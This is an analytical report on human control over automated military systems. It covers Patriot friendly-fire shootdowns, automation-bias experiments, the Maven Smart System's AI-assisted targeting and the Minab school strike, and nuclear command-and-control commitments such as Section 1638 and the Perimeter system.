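During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and hit at least eight. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so Patriot units wrongly engaged about one sortie in 20,000. Measured against Patriot's 11 engagements, the error rate was much higher, at two in 11.

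The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide. An IFF query got no response, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

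They could check little else in that minute. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, so they lacked information about the wider air traffic. Their encrypted IFF was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it.

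The software also contributed to the downing of the Tornado. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types found worldwide, and the aircraft's descent happened to fit them. The inquiry board thought criteria based on Iraq's actual weapons would have been much tighter. It also thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

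After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this was in effect an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

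An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this judgement relied on hindsight, and Central Command eventually decided against any disciplinary action (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). That decision is hard to fault, because the new safeguard gave a person control of the launchers but left the decision to engage to the software, and the person either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

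### What changed afterwards

The British recommendations included requiring every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off and making the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board also wanted the encrypted IFF fixed, and was puzzled that nobody had done so already, since the system had performed poorly in many exercises. It called Patriot's operating method "largely automatic", suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training.

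After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but crews often have too little time to request permission to engage a ballistic missile, so the order made Patriot almost unusable for the rest of the war. Fortunately, there were no more Iraqi missiles to intercept by then.

The Army added oversight to the decisions before a launch and began teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. By 2017, however, Hawley found that training was not much longer and that soldiers still left the job before they had mastered it. Similar errors kept occurring in tests, especially when something unexpected happened. He also doubts that more training would be enough. A general described the crews' work to the Army's researchers as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic",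 and people are bad at that kind of job. The official requirement for "positive human control" made little difference in his experience, because officials would consider it met if somebody was sitting at the console.

### When the crew gets it wrong

Teaching crews to distrust the machine is not a complete answer either. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that its Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew, fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military one. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) lists both this case and the Patriot shootdowns among accidents to which flawed acquisition and software development contributed. The two accounts are compatible, because a computer can hold the right information and still present it in a way a frightened crew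 will misread.

Such accidents still happen. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and there was also a near miss. The strike group had arrived a week earlier and carried out its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen only hours before. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected, and attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

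### Experiments with friend and foe

Experiments can show how often people follow bad advice, at least for simple tasks, whereas accident reports can't, because nobody investigates the occasions when people rejected it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft with partly or fully obscured features. In most rounds an adviser offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished extensive testing, and whether it was right.

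People with a moderate background in AI seemed the most willing to defer to it. They changed their answers after an AI's advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants who failed every practice round changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores.

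Changing an answer can still be reasonable. The average participant got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports a May 2025 experiment in which 236 West Point cadets did the same task, and compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These rates include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the paper's statistical model gives about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, with 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent for the public, but the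 gap in switching remains after the model adjusts for this.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, and treats this as a sign of excessive distrust. That figure is probably misleading. For cadets, it is based on 516 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as rejecting correct advice.

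Perhaps the most useful result for air defence is that an adviser's reputation affected how the cadets responded to it. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly finished testing and in 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Officers should pay attention to test results, but a well-trained officer who does so will go wrong if the service oversells the system, as the Army did with Patriot before 2003.

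The experiments leave out much of what made the Patriot crews' job difficult. The cadets' survey took 12 minutes, with no long watch beforehand and nobody in danger. It also could not measure what happens when a system raises no alarm and the operator therefore does nothing.

### Fewer interceptors to assign

Recent wars have made interceptors scarcer. American THAAD batteries, which intercept missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot, fired more than 100 interceptors during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, about a quarter of the US stock according to press accounts. The sharp rise in requests for one type of Patriot interceptor also suggests scarcity. In 2024, as a student at the Army War College, Guy was already writing about missile defence shortfalls in the Pacific (*Preparing for Protracted Conflict with China*, 2025).

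When interceptors are scarce, the best assignment also depends on how much they may be needed against later attacks. In the example of the city and the base, the four interceptors reduce the expected loss by 7, 2.8, 2.1 and 0.84 in turn. If planners value an interceptor in reserve at 1, the software should hold back the fourth, which would reduce the loss by only 0.84. The base's chance of being hit then rises from 9 to 30 per cent, even though the value assigned to the base has not changed.

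Someone therefore also has to set and justify the reserve value. It depends on how many missiles the enemy has left and how soon new interceptors will arrive, so an error in an ammunition forecast can leave a base with one interceptor instead of two. A commander should at least be able to see and change the reserve value.

Better identification would also save interceptors, because fewer would be fired at decoys. The Pentagon is looking for AI to help with this, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). Any such tool would need to be tested on friendly aircraft as well as decoys. The test would need roughly the proportions of 2003, when there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, because equal numbers of aircraft and missiles would make almost any classifier look safe.

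### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the most ambitious attempt so far to automate the assignment of interceptors to incoming missiles. It could require thousands of interceptors in orbit, which do not exist yet (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). The command software is further along. The programme's first large tests focused on that software and on new links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026).

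General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but think its decision-making software is its hardest and least examined part. They expect the system to assign interceptors within seconds, too fast for a person to decide on each shot.

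At least in a large attack, people would probably not have time to consider each interceptor. Requiring a person to approve every one would then lead to missed shots or approvals given without thought. People could still set the values and the reserve in advance, and decide when to raise the level of automation. That last decision deserves nearly as much care as an order to fire, since the F/A-18 pilot died because an officer misjudged what a change of launcher status would do in automatic mode.

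How much automation is reasonable also depends on what else is in the sky. Golden Dome would do much the same job as Safeguard against warheads in space, and a high degree of automation seems defensible there. To stop cruise missiles over American cities, it would have to work among airliners, as Patriot worked among coalition aircraft. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the command system could later go to US forces overseas. The Army made a similar transfer when it put Safeguard's engagement logic into Patriot without looking hard enough at how different the new surroundings were.

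## Choosing targets and weapons: the Maven Smart System

An attacking force has to find its own targets, unlike an air defence unit, which responds to incoming threats. American combatant commands now use the Maven Smart System to help do this. The software puts intelligence, maps and strike planning on one screen.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the project also produces image-recognition models, whose output the Smart System displays along with much other information. Here, "Maven" means the Smart System. It had more than 50,000 users by May 2026, according to *Written Statement for the Record* by Stanley (2026),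 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

### From sensor to strike

When an enemy truck carrying a missile launcher parks beside a farmhouse, Maven first combines what different sensors have recorded there, such as drone video, radar and intercepted signals. In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Much of this step is ordinary data engineering, but it may save the most time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

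Next, an image-recognition model scans the video and draws a yellow box around the truck, and an analyst is supposed to confirm or correct the label. In early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The models have presumably improved since, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published newer figures.

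An analyst who thinks the truck is worth attacking nominates it as a target. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes a public demonstration in which Stanley did this with "left click, right click, left click". Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes software that does more of the nominating, proposing up to 1,000 targets an hour. Both descriptions could be right if the software fills a list and people pick from it.

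Staff can also add headquarters, depots and other fixed sites to the target list from intelligence databases that record what each building is for. Some of those entries are years old.

Maven then proposes a weapon for each target and a unit to deliver it. Sandboxx calls this part the AI Asset Tasking Recommender. In demonstrations, a user compares the aircraft or launchers within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. This is weapon-target assignment again, except that the software ranks the options and a person chooses.

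The user can order the strike from the same screen. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, based on conversations with Palantir, that a person can approve a target and let the software make every connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information on a phone or tablet. This keeps a human in the loop, but that single approval may be the last chance to stop a mistake.

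After a strike, users assess the damage through the same drones and satellites. The images can show that a missile hit the building it was aimed at, but they may not show that it was the wrong building.

### What the language models do

Language models mostly work on what other software has found, such as objects detected by image recognition. They let an analyst ask about the battlefield in ordinary English, search uploaded documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Hvylya, a Ukrainian site summarising Manson's reporting, describes a rise from 100 to 5,000 targets a day, which matches the combined fiftyfold gain.

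Anthropic's Claude was the first language model in Maven, but its future there is uncertain because of a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Claude was apparently not the only language model in use during the war with Iran. In a sworn declaration from June 2026, cited by Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief said that a government version of xAI's Grok had also contributed to Maven's workflows.

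How close these models come to choosing targets depends partly on how their role is described. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven in the campaign. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. If officers then nominate targets only from those points, the model has strongly influenced the choice even though it did not create the targets.

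### Weapon stocks in the recommendation

Defense One (2026) lists matching munitions with targets among Maven's three core functions, and Al-Monitor (2026) describes the software evaluating available assets before it presents options to a commander. Hvylya adds that it can identify available weapons, calculate flying time and assess loading details. Maven's recommendations therefore seem to take account of which weapons are ready to fire, but it is much less clear whether they take account of how many will be left afterwards.

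Putting a value on keeping a weapon for later can change which weapon the software recommends. In a hypothetical case, a cruise missile has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a truck and a cheap bomb has an 85 per cent chance. If planners value destroying the truck at 10, the missile's expected value is 9 and the bomb's is 8.5, so the missile ranks first. If the missile is scarce and planners put a value of 1 on keeping it, its score drops to 8 and the bomb ranks first. Without that reserve value, the software would recommend the missile every time until the launchers were empty.

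The closest public example is still the XVIII Airborne Corps's link between artillery records and Maven. Showing the expected ammunition use beside each target was only a proposal.

### Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the American campaign was called Operation Epic Fury. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. According to the sworn declaration, more than 2,000 munitions were fired at 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, or about 500 targets a day.

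The administration counted 11,000 targets at the end of March, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 13,000 by the one-month mark. The average for the first month was therefore about 350 to 430 targets a day.

Stanley credits Maven and a related data platform with enabling more than 13,000 strikes and with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also says in the same statement that the time to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours. He does not explain which steps take seconds. Software can produce a recommendation in seconds, but nobody can find out what a building is used for that quickly.

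Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using AI tools and promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Newswav reported. He did not say how many people were approving strikes or how long they had for each.

In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, senior members of the House Armed Services Committee said that they too lacked a clear picture of how AI was being used. The committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, said, "My plate is full already, I'm not looking for detail like that."

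### Minutes per decision

The average time available for a decision is easy to calculate:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ targets

Central Command has not published how many reviewers it has, but CSIS reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps used a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in exercises in 2023 and 2024. The table starts from that number and assumes, hypothetically, that each person works a 12-hour shift and only reviews targets, and that no two people review the same target.

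| Targets per day | 20 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 1 approving officer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 (the sworn figure, averaged) | 29 minutes | 7 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 1,000 (first day in Iran) | 14 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 5,000 (the capacity Hvylya reports) | 2.9 minutes | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |

Central Command probably had many more than 20 people on the job, and staff had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, when they had more time. But information gathered early goes out of date. A careful review of a headquarters may therefore rely on older pictures than a hurried review of a truck found that morning.

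Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes about 167 working hours, or 14 people each working one 12-hour shift. A second, independent check would raise the number to 28. That is a small staff for a campaign of this size, so if reviewers were short of time, it was largely because of how commanders chose to staff and pace the work. It is harder to add commanders with the authority to approve a strike, but they could delegate more of the checking.

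Cukor's percentages support one of the better arguments for Maven. If software reduced data collection from 97 per cent of an analyst's day to 50 per cent, the time left for analysis would grow almost 17-fold. Even with ten times as many targets, the analyst could spend about two-thirds more time on each.

However, the Pentagon can also use the gain to reduce staff. The 20-person cell reportedly matched the performance of an Iraq War cell that drew on more than 2,000 people. If those 2,000 spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, they gave it as many hours as 60 full-time analysts would, which is more than 20 people could give even if they did nothing else. The comparison is rough, since Cukor was speaking loosely and many of the 2,000 were surely not analysts. Still, CSIS's claim that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor" needs evidence about how long people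 spend on each target, and the Pentagon has published only the speed.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known account of very short reviews comes from Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to rate how likely people were to belong to an armed group. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said it had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said a sample check had found an error rate of about 10 per cent, and that officers often spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

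The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Outsiders cannot verify either account because the allegations rest on anonymous sources and the army has not opened its records.

If the sources are right, the check could hardly have worked. Among 1,000 marked names, about 100 would be wrong, and a reviewer who checked only the target's sex would approve every man among them. Just Security cites reports that operators often treated the program's output as if a person had made the decision, which is severe automation bias.

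According to officials' public descriptions, Maven mostly deals with objects and places. Its reviewers can look at a picture of a truck and judge whether the label is right. A claim that someone belongs to an armed group is much harder to check, since the evidence may be phone records and contacts that take hours to read.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to O'Connor, it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

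The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. In testimony, Cooper said only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. But Associated Press (2026) reports that at least one American missile struck the school, and that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed with people familiar with a preliminary inquiry that the inquiry also pointed to US forces and to an error on the target list.

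The origin of the error is fairly clear. American databases still listed the school building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that a wall separated the two by 2016 at the latest. The school also had its own website.

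Some analysts had noticed the change, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report on the unreleased inquiry. The satellite images showed a playground, sports markings and separate entrances, but nobody had entered this information in the main targeting database. Just Security adds that commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

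The role of AI is disputed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. It also cites officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Bloomberg's later account lists heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures, along with the old intelligence, the wrong classification and the compressed timelines.

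No published finding identifies a particular output, from Maven or from a language model, that put the school on the list or kept it there, so investigators have not publicly shown that AI chose the school. People left the record out of date, but their error does not clear the software. The evidence against the record was in satellite images and on a public website, and Maven is meant to bring such scattered evidence together. An officer approving the strike would probably have seen a target labelled as a military facility. More time would have helped only if the officer had used it to check whether the label was correct, as the legal duty to take precautions in attack arguably requires.

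Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also review planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. The Decoder mentions a similar idea, an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps.

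These checks look like one of the best uses of AI in targeting. Suppose five of 1,000 planned targets are civilian buildings, and the software flags four of them along with a tenth of the rest. Analysts would have to examine about 104 flags. At half an hour each, that would take 52 hours, or about a day for five people, to avoid striking four civilian buildings. The fifth would stay on the target list. Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases, so unless someone updates them, the same wrong entry can come back in the next plan.

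### The September hearing and the military's answer

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). This appears to be the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission listed five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none representing the armed forces or Palantir.

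In June, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had warned that militaries are using AI to help choose targets, decide how much force an attack needs and judge how serious the likely civilian harm is. An officer who approves only the final strike may never examine the judgement about civilian harm. Steven Feldstein, the Carnegie witness, later told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets. He also thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

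The military has made its case mostly outside that hearing. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that commanders decide on every strike. Retired officers have defended the same position in Task & Purpose. Votel favours AI in target selection because it can go through data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the process leading to a strike from AI that controls that process.

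Deptula's distinction is sensible, but it is hard to apply without knowing what reviewers do. Maven is supporting them if they reject a fair share of proposals for good reasons, but it is close to controlling the outcome if they approve nearly everything within seconds, whatever the formal procedure. The Pentagon could publish rejection rates and median review times without revealing any targets, though it might object that an enemy could learn something from these figures.

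Larry Lewis, who used to advise the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards. He puts less weight on whether a person or a machine decides. He also said that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm. Just Security reports that the Trump administration has significantly cut the resources for these after-the-fact reviews. It also found that nearly all the bills it examined, which senators introduced in May and June 2026, require some form of human control but do not specify how much time and information a reviewer needs.

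### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon has revised its targeting doctrine, which guides commanders in choosing and attacking targets. Bloomberg examined the internal document in June 2026, and *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), an article on Life.ru, a Russian news site that receives state funding, summarises Bloomberg's report. According to this summary, the doctrine allows for a move from systems in which an operator always decides to systems in which AI initiates actions while a person supervises. The stated reasons are the speed of future combat and rivals' progress, which may require fully autonomous systems.

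A Joint Staff spokesman said the changes followed years of work. A Pentagon official added that current technology does not select and strike targets by itself and that commanders keep full control. Both statements are consistent with the revision, which concerns what commanders may do later. It would shift some targeting from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, although the Pentagon's separate Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons would still apply.

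The argument for speed is strong for a launcher that may drive away in ten minutes, as it is for an incoming missile, but weak for a building. A sensible doctrine would allow quicker decisions about mobile weapons and require a fresh check of every fixed site shortly before the strike. According to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, which suggests the campaign could have taken more time over buildings.

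## AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons

Governments are closer to agreement on human control of nuclear weapons than on human control of any other military use of AI. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The survey, last reviewed in July 2026, has no entry for Israel or North Korea. Most of the seven states promise that a person will make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they are much vaguer about the software that person may rely on to judge whether an attack is under way.

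### From the sensor to the launch crew

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can take less than half as long. A president who wanted to respond before the missiles landed would have only a few minutes to decide.

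AI could enter nuclear decision-making at six points, including early warning, communications and planning. In early warning, satellites first detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and ground radars detect the missile later, once it rises above their horizon. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes the existing American systems as semi-automated and thinks AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. In communications, AI could route messages around damaged links or detect intruders. Planners, who prepare attack options long before any crisis, could use it to match warheads to targets.

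During a crisis, a program could also advise the leader by summarising the warning, guessing at the enemy's intentions or ranking the options. The next step is authorisation. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and must prove their identity with a code. Finally, crews check that the order is genuine and launch the missiles.

The nuclear powers rule out letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They leave room, mostly by implication, for AI in warning, communications and planning. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy, for example, promises political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which assumes that there may be some. Advising the leader is the least settled use. Some states promise to keep people involved in informing the decision, but the statements that the Arms Control Association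 quotes do not forbid a program from recommending a response. The association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle of human control over the decision into practice.

### Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known example used to argue for human judgement is the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from satellites monitoring American missile fields. The computer reported a launch from the United States and, within minutes, four more. It gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Tension was already high, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier.

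By his own account, Petrov telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm, although Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes him as deciding not to alert them. Petrov thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which he knew was new, and operators looking directly at the satellite images could not see a launch. Ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because real missiles would still have been below the horizon. Petrov later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. He knew he was right only after minutes had passed and no missiles had arrived.

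Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the system had mistaken for missile exhaust.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation, so the claim that he alone prevented a war is an exaggeration. He controlled the warning, several steps before anyone would have decided on a response. A promise to keep humans in control of only the final decision would not ensure that a human still does the job he did.

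He also relied on information that the computer lacked. He had a sense of how many missiles a sensible enemy would fire first, and he knew that the system's designers had rushed it into service.

### How automatic Perimeter was

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", because its leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order a response. The system, which entered service in 1985, was meant to ensure that the order to retaliate still went out. It used conventional sensors and fixed rules, not machine learning.

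The fullest accounts of Perimeter come from former Soviet officers, including Valery Yarynich, who worked on it, and from the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed several of them. According to these accounts, the system was inactive in normal times, but the leadership could switch it on in a crisis and so give permission in advance. It then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as shaking ground, flashes and radiation, and checked whether it could still reach the General Staff.

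If the system detected explosions and the communications link was down, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They had to confirm that the leadership had given permission, that contact was lost and that nuclear weapons had gone off. They could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

By this description, Perimeter was semi-automatic, because people had to switch it on and others had to fire the command rockets. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers also considered a version without the officers and that the leadership rejected it. Some former officials have described a more automatic system, and outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty.

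Yarynich thought the system made war less likely because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once. This serious argument would also apply to a modern version. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build its own automated response system using AI, because new weapons were shortening the time to decide.

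However, the role of the officers in the bunker was close to a formality. They were cut off from their commanders, got most of their information from the sensors, and had instructions that amounted to three yes-or-no questions. An officer might have refused, as Petrov in effect did, but would have had much less information than Petrov. Perimeter would nevertheless satisfy a rule that only required a human in the loop.

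### Section 1638

Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI should leave intact the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. This means that someone must act before a launch can go ahead. A system that launched unless an officer stopped it would not meet this requirement, so the section favours a human in the loop over a human on the loop.

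A statement of policy of this kind has little binding force. Because it is part of a statute, officials can't dismiss it as one administration's preference, and members of Congress can cite it when they question a programme. But such statements normally create no duty that a court would enforce. This one describes what "should not" happen, and it carries no penalty and withholds no money. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and several House members introduced a bill that would have gone further by barring federal funds for any system that launches a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

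The phrase "in execution of" covers what happens after the president has decided. If faulty software convinced a president that missiles were on their way and the president ordered a launch, every officer who carried out the order would still be taking a positive human action.

Senior officers have set much the same limit. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and favoured AI almost everywhere else, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, which operates the American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decisions but must never make them. He also wanted AI to help his staff analyse data faster. The command has remained interested in the subject. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) describes how researchers from the Institute for Security and Technology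 went to the command's symposium that summer to discuss their work on AI in nuclear command and control.

In May 2026 the Trump administration restated the policy, in slightly different words, in a report for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The 2026 report promises one, in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions". The change may be only editorial, but read strictly, the older text requires a person at every critical step, while one person somewhere in the process of informing the president might satisfy the newer text.

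### What the states have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest of the early commitments in August 2022, in a paper for the same treaty's previous review conference. Their commitment covers both informing and executing decisions, and the 2024 Seoul summit on military AI repeated its wording. In May 2024 the State Department official Paul Dean urged China and Russia to make a similar statement, as The News reported. China did so that November, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Peru and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

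Their sentence was the first time that the two countries had taken this position jointly, but it is narrower than the Western text of 2022. The main commitments differ mostly in how much of the process they cover:

| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover warning and advice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Yes, where they are critical |
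| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Execution of the president's decisions | No |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems as a whole | Yes |
| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| Russia, report for the 2026 review conference | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field | Unclear |

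Russia's phrase could cover nearly anything. In 2024 Russia also opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define the term. That objection is self-serving but partly fair, since states and authors define the term differently. China's white paper of November 2025 calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" without defining which systems are relevant.

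### The General Assembly resolution

Mexico tried to turn these separate statements into a common standard. Its delegate introduced a draft resolution on 30 October 2025 and stressed that it would cost nothing and create no new mechanism, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

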